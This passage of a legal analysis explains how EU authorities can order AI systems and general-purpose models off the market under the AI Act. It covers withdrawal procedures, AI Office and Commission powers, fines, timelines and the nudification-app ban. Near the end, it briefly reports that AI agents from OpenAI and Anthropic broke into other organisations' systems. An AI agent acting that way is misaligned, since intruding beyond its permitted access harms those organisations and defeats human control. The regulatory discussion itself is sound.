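| A general image generator without adequate safeguards | Must add safeguards or stop supplying it | Can use it for lawful work |
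| A general image generator whose adequate safeguards a user gets around | Can keep supplying it but must correct the misuse | Must not use it for the prohibited material |
| A lawful request that accidentally produces the material | Must have adequate safeguards | Does not break the ban |

This division puts the burden of stopping mainly on the company that can repair the system. If the provider of editing software neglected the safeguards, a photo studio that uses the software does not have to give it up. But a studio that deliberately makes the prohibited images cannot defend itself by blaming the provider.

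Under Article 5, as under Article 20, the provider of a general tool can repair it instead of discontinuing it, but Article 5 gives the provider less time. If the tool has no adequate safeguards, the provider must not supply it to new customers while building them. If the safeguards are adequate and someone finds a new way around them, the provider can probably keep the tool available as long as it corrects the problem.

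A person who makes such images for personal reasons is not a deployer, so the ban on use does not apply to them, although criminal law may.

### Correction after an open-source release

The new ban covers open-source systems, but recital 12 does not list the corrective measures a provider should take after an open-source release. The provider could publish a corrected version, warn users about the old one and ask hosting sites to remove it. Nothing in the recital suggests that the provider must disable copies on other people's computers, which it usually could not do.

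The test of "significant technical modification" also limits the provider's responsibility. The provider probably never had adequate safeguards if a user can remove them by changing one setting, but it has a good defence if a third party has to retrain the system to make it produce the material. A third party who then offers the retrained version under their own name becomes a provider and must stop supplying it.

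The ban applies to AI systems, so it is less clear how it applies when a developer publishes only a model's weights. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and also "gateway" sites, which direct visitors to undressing apps. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. That total includes search records for pages that may never have held an image. They found live manipulated images of eight members. They also found 22 members on gateway sites, which may neither provide nor use an AI system themselves. The Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

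Draft guidelines for the new bans may soon reduce some of these uncertainties. The Commission is consulting on them until January 8, 2027, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reported. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, The Brussels Times reported. Companies in those countries must still stop, but if one ignores the ban, there may not yet be an authority ready to act against it.

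## The power of EU and national authorities to order an AI system off the market

If a company keeps a dangerous or illegal AI system running, a public authority can order it to stop. For most systems this is a national market surveillance authority, which follows the procedure in Article 79 of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus gave the European Commission's AI Office sole charge of some other systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider.

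The national procedure has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but authorities can enforce only duties that already apply. For now these are mainly the bans in Article 5 and the transparency rules in Article 50, such as the duty to mark AI-generated images. Since the newest bans took effect on December 2, 2026, authorities have also been able to act against apps that undress people in photos without their consent. Until December 2027, they cannot order the software firm's loan assistant off the market for failing the high-risk requirements.

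### From suspicion to an order

The procedure starts when an authority has sufficient reason to believe that an AI system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The potential harm must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, given the system's purpose and its normal or foreseeable use. This test comes from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The regulation contains the general rules for checking products on the EU market and also applies to AI systems.

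An authority may begin to suspect an AI system after a deployer's report under Article 26(5), a provider's report under Article 20 or its own investigation. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can also complain. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not require it to open a case for each one.

The responsible authority depends on how the system is used. When a bank uses a high-risk system for lending, its financial supervisor is normally responsible. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, supervise high-risk systems used in policing, migration and the courts. For regulated products such as medical devices, the authority that already checks the product also enforces the AI rules. If the law on that product has an equivalent procedure, the authority follows that procedure instead of the one in Article 79.

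The authority then evaluates whether the system complies with the whole Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If fundamental rights are at risk, it must involve the national bodies that protect them. The provider of a high-risk system must give the authority full access to its documentation and its training and testing data. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. It can also obtain a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it.

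The software firm may know little about the model inside its loan assistant. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, it can ask the AI Office under Osborne Clarke's text of Article 75(3). The Office must then supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant.

The evaluation itself has no time limit. An authority with few technical staff could take many months, and Article 79 would not require the provider to stop in the meantime.

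If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it must without undue delay order the relevant operator to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days or any shorter period set by the relevant product law. "Operator" includes deployers, so the authority could send an order to the bank as well as to the software firm.

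The authority must normally allow the operator at least 10 working days to respond before it issues the order. It must state the exact grounds for the order and explain how the operator can challenge it. In an urgent case the authority can issue the order first, but it must hear the operator as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

An operator that receives an order must correct all the affected systems it has made available in the EU, including those in other member states. If the software firm obeys an order from the Irish authority, for example, its customers in Spain and Poland should also receive a corrected assistant or lose access to the faulty one. The authority does not need approval from the Commission or the other member states, but it must inform them of its findings and its order if the problem extends beyond its own country.

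### When the operator does not comply

If the operator does not take adequate action by the deadline, the authority must take provisional measures itself. It can prohibit or restrict the supply of the system, withdraw it or recall it, but only on its own national market.

The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states of these measures without undue delay. The notice identifies the system and its supply chain, describes the risk and includes the operator's arguments. It also names the cause, which can be one or more of the following:

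- a practice banned by Article 5
- a failure to meet the high-risk requirements
- a breach of the transparency rules in Article 50
- a flaw in the technical standards that the provider relied on

The other authorities and the Commission have three months from receiving the notice to object. If none objects, the measure counts as justified, and every other national authority must, without undue delay, take appropriate restrictive measures, such as withdrawing the system from its market.

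The three-month period drops to 30 days only if the system breaks one of the bans in Article 5. The full three months therefore still apply to a high-risk system with severe defects, although the non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 79* describes the shorter period as covering "serious non-compliance".

If another authority objects, or if the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission decides under Article 81. It consults the authority and the operator and has six months to decide, or 60 days for a banned practice. Both periods run from the original notice, so if an authority objects on the last day of the three-month objection period, the Commission has three months left to decide.

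If the Commission upholds a country's measure against an AI system, all member states must restrict the system. If it rejects the measure, that country must lift it. Article 81 does not suspend the measure while the Commission considers the case, so the system should stay off that country's market in the meantime. If a flawed standard caused the problem, the Commission must also start the EU procedure for challenging that standard.

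Authorities in other countries may be able to act sooner. Under Regulation 2019/1020, when one national authority decides that a product is non-compliant, the others must presume that it is, unless one of them reaches the opposite conclusion in its own investigation. An authority in a second country could rely on this presumption, instead of repeating the whole evaluation, to order the software firm to act.

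### Misclassified systems and compliant systems that are still dangerous

A system intended for a listed high-risk use can avoid the high-risk rules if its provider concludes, under Article 6(3), that it poses no significant risk. The software firm might argue, for instance, that its assistant only sorts documents for the loan officer. Article 80 lets the authority check that conclusion. Providers must register exempted systems in the EU database, and the authority can use it to choose which ones to examine.

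If the authority finds that the system is high-risk after all, it must order the provider to bring the system into compliance and take appropriate corrective action. It can set a deadline, but the maximum of 15 working days does not apply. A longer period makes sense because a provider that has skipped the high-risk rules may need months to write the documentation and complete a conformity assessment. But Article 80 does not expressly require the provider to take the system off the market during that time. The authority would have to demand this as a corrective action.

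A provider that misses the deadline faces fines, and the authority then continues with the provisional measures, notices and objection periods of Article 79. If the provider misclassified the system on purpose to avoid the rules, it faces a fine for that too.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. For example, a system that ranks emergency calls might pass all its accuracy tests but regularly delay ambulances to one remote district. Article 20 would not require the provider to correct or remove this system, because that duty depends on a breach of the Act. A provider that became aware of the risk would only have to investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The authority, however, must order the operator to remove the risk.

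An order under Article 82 can protect public interests beyond health, safety and fundamental rights. The authority can set a deadline, with no fixed maximum, and the operator must act on all the affected systems it has supplied in the EU. The member state must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then decides whether the measure is justified and can propose a different one, but it has no time limit.

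An authority can also have a system withdrawn for formal faults, such as a missing CE marking (the sign that a product conforms to EU rules) or missing technical documentation. Under Article 83, the authority first orders the provider to correct the fault. If the fault persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit the supply of the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The exemption for older high-risk systems limits all these powers. If the exemption covers the software firm's assistant, an authority probably cannot use Article 79 or Article 82 to enforce the high-risk rules against the assistant.

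### General powers and the faster route for serious risks

Regulation 2019/1020 gives market surveillance authorities a minimum set of powers over any product that breaks EU product law or endangers its users' health or safety. An authority can order a company to correct the product, keep it off the market, withdraw or recall it immediately, destroy it, or make it inoperable. It can also require warnings or impose conditions on sales, but only if the risk arises in certain circumstances or for certain users.

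The power to make a product inoperable is the closest to a power to shut a system down. An authority could presumably use it to order a provider to switch off a chatbot that runs on the provider's own servers.

These general powers may also cover systems outside Article 82, which applies only to high-risk systems. If a general chatbot broke no rule but endangered its users' health, the authority could not use Article 82, but it could argue that Regulation 2019/1020 allows it to act. The provider could reply that the AI Act's more specific rules take precedence over that regulation, and that the Act deliberately limited the power to act against compliant systems to high-risk ones. The text does not clearly settle the point.

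Member states can let their authorities use these powers directly or require them to go through another public body or a court. In some countries, an authority may therefore need a judge's approval before ordering a withdrawal, which could cause a delay not covered in Article 79.

Authorities can act faster when a risk is serious, meaning that its likelihood and severity call for rapid intervention, even if the harm is not immediate. The authority must prohibit the product, or have it withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would eliminate the risk. It must base its decision on a risk assessment, and the existence of a safer competing product does not by itself make a risk serious. Because the authority can postpone the hearing in urgent cases, it could in principle order a withdrawal on the day it finishes the assessment. If the risk or the measure has effects beyond its country, it must notify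 the Commission immediately through the EU's rapid alert system.

If nothing else can eliminate a serious risk, the authority can require the removal of online content about the product. If the company refuses, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access to its website or app. This could be the only practical way to act against a provider that has no staff or property in the EU and ignores every order.

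For high-risk systems, the AI Act also requires the authority to take appropriate measures under the serious-risk rules within seven days of receiving a serious-incident report. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 73 gives the provider up to 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. After a death, the authority should therefore act no more than 17 days after the provider learns of it. The measure can be milder than a withdrawal if the authority concludes that the risk is not serious.

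Authorities can also intervene before a system reaches the market. If a serious incident occurs while a provider is testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions, the authority can suspend or end the test.

### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

Before July 2026, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Act did not expressly exclude national authorities from supervising it as well. The Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made the AI Office solely responsible for two groups of systems:

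- systems based on a general-purpose AI model, if the same provider or companies in the same corporate group developed both the model and the system
- systems that form all or part of a very large online platform or search engine, as designated under the EU's Digital Services Act

The first group has four exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws listed in the Act, such as medical devices
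- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities or financial institutions, insofar as they fall under the Act's rule on financial supervision
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice

The third exception refers to Article 74(6), which covers only financial institutions, so it is unclear when a system provided by a police force would qualify. The exceptions also apply only to the first group, so on a literal reading the AI Office would supervise a system built into a very large platform even if the system belonged to one of the excepted fields. A recital leaves supervision of systems used by the EU's own institutions to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

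In the running example, the developer made both the chatbot and its model, so the AI Office supervises the developer as the chatbot's provider. The software firm built its loan assistant on another company's model, so a national authority supervises the firm. If the developer bought the software firm, the AI Office would take over supervision of the assistant, even if the software stayed the same. If a bank trained its own general-purpose model and built its own loan assistant on it, a national authority would still supervise the assistant because of the financial exception.

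The AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. National authorities supervise all other deployers. If a bank's staff use a developer's chatbot, the AI Office can order the developer to withdraw it, and the national authority can order the bank to stop using it. Under the Act, the national authority cannot order the developer to do anything.

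This division affects the new ban on sexual images of people without their consent. Members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia were not ready to enforce the ban. In those countries, the AI Office can still act against a company that offers an image generator built on its own model. But it has no power over a photo studio that deliberately uses the generator to make such images, and there may be no national authority ready to act.

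The European Union justified the change partly on the grounds that the Commission already had sole responsibility for general-purpose models. If the same company makes the model and the chatbot, a fault in one may well be a fault in the other, and a single investigation can cover both. Sole responsibility also prevents 27 countries from reaching different conclusions about the same product. But if the AI Office is slow or short of staff, no national authority can act against the provider in its place. The Omnibus requires the Office to have adequate resources but does not specify how many staff it needs.

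For very large platforms and search engines, a recital makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for examining an AI system. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

### How the AI Office investigates and orders a stop

The Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. Article 75a gives the Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority, including the power to order a company to withdraw a system or make it inoperable. These powers apply to systems, while the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model comes from Article 93.

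The AI Office can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it must tell the company when it opens one. It can request information informally or demand it by formal decision. The company does not have to answer an informal request, but it faces a fine if it gives a false answer. The AI Office's officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can also order a company to provide access to its system, explain it and preserve data.

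Article 75b allows the company to offer commitments during an investigation, such as disabling its chatbot's image generator until it has better filters. The AI Office can make those commitments binding and close the case, so a company could stop part of its system on terms it proposed. The office can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if it supplied incomplete or misleading information.

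Without such a settlement, Article 75c requires the AI Office to send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. The company normally has at least 10 working days to respond, and Article 75d gives it access to the file, except for confidential information and internal documents. If the AI Office then finds a breach, it adopts a formal decision and, where relevant, orders the company to comply within a "reasonable period", which has no maximum length. The AI Office must publish the decision and name the company.

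In an urgent case, the AI Office could probably order a withdrawal before finishing the steps in Article 75c. A recital of the Omnibus confirms that the Office can use the corrective measures in Regulation 2019/1020 as they stand, and these include immediate withdrawal. It would still have to hear the company before the order or soon after it.

Before deciding to prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall a system on a national market, the AI Office must notify that country's authority of its intention. It does not need the authority's consent, and the Act sets no waiting period. Member states have three months to object to a national measure, but Articles 75 to 75d contain no equivalent period for the AI Office's decisions. The company can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

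To enforce its orders, the AI Office can impose fines, as well as periodic penalties that accumulate for each day the company fails to comply. The periodic penalties can reach 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The legal text refers to "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", but lawmakers can hardly have meant 5% of a year's turnover for each day of delay. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, or about €27.4 million a day, would pay up to €1.37 million a day.

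Periodic penalties might not persuade every company to withdraw a profitable system. A company that earns a fifth of its turnover from the system would lose that share by withdrawing it, while the penalties for refusing cost at most 5% of daily turnover. Fines for the breach itself and the threat of blocked access add to the pressure to withdraw.

A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can ask the AI Office to examine the case. The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules it may have broken and give well-founded reasons for the suspicion. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. After four months, the national authority may therefore have only a promise to investigate. Meanwhile, the national authority can act against deployers in its country if their own use of the system breaks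 the Act.

Serious incidents should be handled faster. Providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises report these incidents to the Office instead of to national authorities. Like those authorities, the Office has seven days to take appropriate measures.

### A calendar for one withdrawal

Suppose the software firm launches a newly designed loan assistant on January 3, 2028, after the high-risk rules have begun to apply. On January 10 a bank reports to the firm and the national authority that the assistant rejects almost every applicant over 60. The firm insists nothing is wrong and never agrees to change or withdraw the assistant.

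The software firm is independent of the model's developer in the national case, but the developer owns it in the two AI Office cases. In those two cases, the AI Office either opens an investigation itself on January 10 or receives a request from the national authority that day and takes the full four months to reply.

The calendar assumes eight weeks for each evaluation, 10 working days for the firm to respond to the findings, and then 15 working days for it to comply, or three weeks in the AI Office cases. The eight weeks and the three weeks are guesses, because the law sets no limit on how long an evaluation can take and the AI Office only has to allow a reasonable period for compliance.

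| Step | National authority | AI Office, on its own initiative | AI Office, after a national request |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | January 10 | January 10 | January 10 |
| Investigation begins | January 10 | January 10 | May 10 |
| Firm receives the findings | March 6 | March 6 | July 5 |
| Time to respond ends | March 20 | March 20 | July 19 |
| Order to the firm | March 21 | March 21 | July 20 |
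| Deadline to comply | April 11 | April 11 | August 10 |
| Withdrawal in the first country | April 12 | April 12 | August 11 |
| Withdrawal across the EU | From July 12, or from October 12 if another authority objects and the Commission upholds the measure | April 12 | August 11 |

An EU-wide withdrawal by the national route takes about six months without an objection and nine months with one. Each country's authority must then act "without undue delay", so the assistant may disappear from some markets later than from others. The AI Office needs three months if it starts at once, because its decision can cover every national market. If it waits four months before opening the case, the total is seven months, longer than an unopposed national case.

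The national authority also protects people in its own country first. When it acts, banks in that country lose the assistant on April 12, while banks elsewhere may keep using it until July or October. If the AI Office replies slowly, the provider can supply the assistant everywhere until August. Banks that have reason to expect a risk must still suspend it themselves under Article 26(5).

Most of the difference would disappear if the firm obeyed the national order, because it would then have to correct or withdraw the assistant throughout the EU by April 11. If the case concerned a practice banned by Article 5, the EU-wide dates in the national case would be earlier, May 12 without an objection and June 11 with one.

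The incident rules could shorten the timeline much further. Illegal discrimination against older applicants could count as a serious incident, because EU law protects the right to equal treatment. The firm would then have to report it by January 25, and the authority would have to take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, by February 1. But that deadline depends on the provider's report, and this firm denies there is anything to report.

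## The Commission's power over general-purpose AI models

When the fault lies in a general-purpose AI model itself, only the European Commission can act against the model's provider. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026. By December 6 it had not announced any request to take a model off the market.

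### How a case begins

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, the part of the Act on general-purpose AI models, under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The AI Office carries out the enforcement. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. If the developer in the running example released its model in May 2025, the Commission cannot yet enforce Chapter V against that model.

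The AI Office monitors providers itself, but others can prompt it to act. A downstream provider, such as the software firm that built the loan assistant, can complain about the model's provider. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and give reasons. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The bank cannot use this channel because it only uses the assistant, but it can complain to a national authority.

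Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

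A simple majority of the panel must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

### Requests for information and evaluations

The Commission will normally start by asking for documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request the provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline, but the Act does not specify how much time the provider must get.

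If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the AI Act, after consulting the AI Board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if the provider's paperwork is complete.

Under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, along with every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work, if the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Such logs could show the provider which weaknesses the evaluators were testing for.

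CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft of these rules. It argued that switching off logs conflicts with the provider's duty to keep its model secure. It also opposed letting the Commission appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators, because the same panel issues the alerts. The final regulation permits both switching off logs and appointing panel members as evaluators.

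The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, access or measures, but the provider cannot insist on one. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, if criminals were using the model to break into hospital networks, the provider might offer to limit the model's hacking abilities to verified security professionals.

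If a provider breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen proceedings it had closed. Article 101 does not list such a breach as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to show that the provider had also infringed the Act or ignored a requested measure.

### Three measures with different conditions

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures "where necessary and appropriate". Only one of the three measures has a further condition:

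| Measure | Further condition | Possible request to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None, but the measure must serve compliance with those two articles | Give the software firm the missing documentation |
| Implement mitigation measures | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level | Train the model to refuse to write attack software |
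| Restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it | None | Stop offering the model to customers in the EU |

Article 93 sets fewer written conditions for recall, the most drastic measure, than for mitigation. Read literally, it would let the Commission request a recall without evaluating the model, although the Commission must evaluate the model before requesting mitigation such as a better filter. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are also not limited to models with systemic risk.

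In practice the Commission would probably have to try milder measures first, or explain why they would not work. A recall is hardly "necessary" if a filter would remove the danger. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* shows that model providers have the same basic rights as companies facing a product withdrawal. The Commission must therefore normally hear the provider before acting.

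Article 93's compliance measure also doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the special duties for models with systemic risk. It covers only Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright, cooperation and authorised representatives. If a developer neglected its security or failed to report a serious incident, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but could not use the compliance measure to tell it to start meeting that duty. The Commission would instead have to evaluate the model and request mitigation, or restrict the model's supply.

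### "Request" and the fine behind it

Article 93 uses the word "request", which suggests that a provider can refuse. Articles 91 and 92 use the same word, but they add that the provider "shall" supply the information or access, and Article 93 has no such sentence. To fill this gap, the Future of Life Institute cites Article 53(3), which obliges model providers to cooperate with the Commission.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if a provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that lawmakers wanted such fines. A request under Article 93 therefore has nearly the same legal effect as an order, and a provider could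 presumably challenge it before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Commission can also fine providers for breaking the rules themselves, for withholding information or supplying misleading information, and for refusing access to a model. The current text of Article 101 sets the same maximum of 3% of turnover for all these grounds, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access.

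Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft had allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. The Commission can request a restriction without first opening fine proceedings.

A company may pay a fine and keep its model running. With €10 billion in turnover, it would risk a fine of up to €300 million. If the model brought in €2 billion a year in the EU, it would bring in that much in about eight weeks. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" but sets no rate for them and does not clearly authorise them. If the company still refused to stop the model, the Commission could probably fine it again, but would need a new decision to do so.

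Articles 88 to 94 do not allow the Commission to disable a model directly or to make internet companies block it. The Commission has more leverage if the developer also sells a chatbot built on the model, because the AI Office can order the chatbot off the market and impose daily penalties. Neither measure would end the software firm's access to the model.

### Urgent cases

The implementing regulation added a faster procedure, in force since August 10, 2026. Under its Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures by decision, including keeping a model off the market, without first finishing an evaluation. To do so, it needs an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

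CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete this power. It argued that the AI Act and the EU's product safety rules allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot give the Commission powers that the Act does not. The objection is serious because the implementing regulation rests on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which authorise detailed rules on evaluations and fine proceedings but do not mention keeping a model off the market.

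A provider would have a reasonable case for challenging interim measures in court. The Commission could argue that they only bring forward a restriction that Article 93 already allows, but Article 93 calls for a request, while Article 5(3) allows an order. If a provider ignored the order, the Commission would also have to decide which ground in Article 101 it could use for a fine, because Article 101 does not list interim measures.

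CCIA Europe also complained that providers would have no right to be heard. That objection is weaker, because Article 94 of the Act gives model providers this right, although in urgent cases the hearing can take place after the measure is taken.

Article 5(3) allows the Commission to take interim measures "before opening proceedings" for a fine. The phrase may have been intended to mean "even before", but on a literal reading the Commission loses this power once it opens a case, at the point when it may have learned how serious the danger is. It could still make a request under Article 93.

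### What recalling a model could mean

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so the Commission would have to adapt both terms to models. Restriction is easier to interpret, because the Act's definition of "making available on the market" also covers models, and means supplying them commercially for distribution or use in the EU, whether paid or free. For example, the Commission could ask the developer to accept no new customers, or to supply the model only to hospitals and universities.

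The effect of a recall would depend on who holds the weights. If they are on the developer's servers, the developer can end access for EU customers, so withdrawal and recall have the same effect. The software firm's assistant would then stop working unless the firm had another model ready. Article 93 does not require notice to downstream providers or a transition period for them, and only the model's provider has a right to be heard. CCIA Europe warned that measures against a model could affect many applications built on it.

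If the developer has licensed the weights to the software firm, which runs them on its own machines, a recall would mean getting the firm to delete or disable its copy. The developer could do this only if the licence or the software allowed it. Article 93 covers only providers of models, so the Commission would send its request to the developer and could not use that article to order the firm or the bank to stop using the model.

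If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer could do little more than remove its download page and ask other sites to remove their copies. CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models, and the same applies to a recall. A developer that had done everything it could would have a good defence against a fine, because Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent conduct.

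The Commission's power also has a geographic limit. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Act covers model providers wherever they are based, but only if they place a model on the EU market. The Commission can restrict a model's supply only within the EU, and the same limit presumably applies to withdrawal and recall. An American developer could therefore comply by blocking customers in the EU while still selling the model everywhere else.

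Removing a model from the EU market would work well against a danger to its users, but less well against one that crosses borders. If criminals on another continent used the model to attack hospitals, its removal would not protect a hospital in Lyon. Mitigation measures might protect the hospital better, because a developer that retrains its model for Europe will probably supply the safer version to everyone.

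### Systemic-risk duties and the Code of Practice

Article 20 requires providers of high-risk systems to correct or remove them in some cases, but Articles 53 to 55 place no similar duty on providers of general-purpose AI models. Most model providers only have to document their model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation and information duties.

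Article 55 also requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Withdrawing the model could be the only way to mitigate a very large risk, and a provider that kept selling it might then break Article 55. But the article does not mention withdrawal or set a limit on acceptable risk.

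Under the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, signatories promise to proceed with developing, supplying or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must first hold the model back, restrict its supply (for example through licence terms), withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. They must also add safeguards and then reassess the risks.

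If a developer that has signed the Code finds that a new version of its model can break into hospital networks without human help, it must compare this capability with the risk levels in its own safety framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer cannot release the version until stronger safeguards have reduced the risk. If it discovers the capability after release, it may have to shut off access.

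This is the closest thing to a duty to stop a general-purpose model in EU practice. It also covers development and internal use, which Article 20 does not. But the developer writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk, much as it would have written its own shutdown conditions under California's SB 1047. The AI Office can read and criticise the framework, but the developer does not need its approval for each release.

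To fine a signatory that broke this promise, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed to mitigate systemic risk under Article 55, because Article 101 does not list breaches of the Code as grounds for a fine. The broken promise would be useful evidence, since signatories rely on the Code to demonstrate that they comply.

According to Christoph, the Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has not made the Code's commitment to withdraw a model. The Commission has told companies that have not signed to expect more requests for information. It will focus on whether signatories follow the Code.

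### When a national authority finds the fault in a model

Suppose a national authority finds in 2028 that the loan assistant rejects older applicants because of how the developer trained the underlying model. The authority can order the software firm to correct or withdraw the assistant, but it cannot order the developer to retrain or withdraw the model, even if dozens of other systems have the same fault.

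The authority can ask the AI Office for information about the model. Under Article 88(2), it can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, where this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its work. Article 88 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer, whereas the AI Office has four months to reply about systems that it alone supervises.

The Future of Life Institute suggests that individuals could start this process by complaining to a market surveillance authority, because the article on such complaints does not expressly exclude complaints about models. A rejected applicant, for example, could complain about the model, and the authority could pass the matter to the Commission. The institute notes that nobody has yet confirmed this reading in practice.

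Even if the Commission wanted to act, it might find that the developer had broken no rule. Articles 53 and 54 do not require a model to be accurate or fair. For the most capable models, the Commission treats threats to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk, but one biased loan product would probably be too small to count. The Commission could rely on the open wording of its power to restrict a model, but a court might ask why a restriction was "appropriate" if the developer had complied with the Act. The realistic remedy would be for the software firm to correct the bias in its own system or switch models.

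### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission planned to talk with providers before issuing any orders. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office and providers discuss how to manage risk, "a first tool of choice". The AI Office had held these talks for a year and intended to continue or intensify them. It may use its formal powers when talks are not sufficient.

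The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed to Euractiv in an interview that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

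After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in the summer, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU, although a restriction would depend on that.

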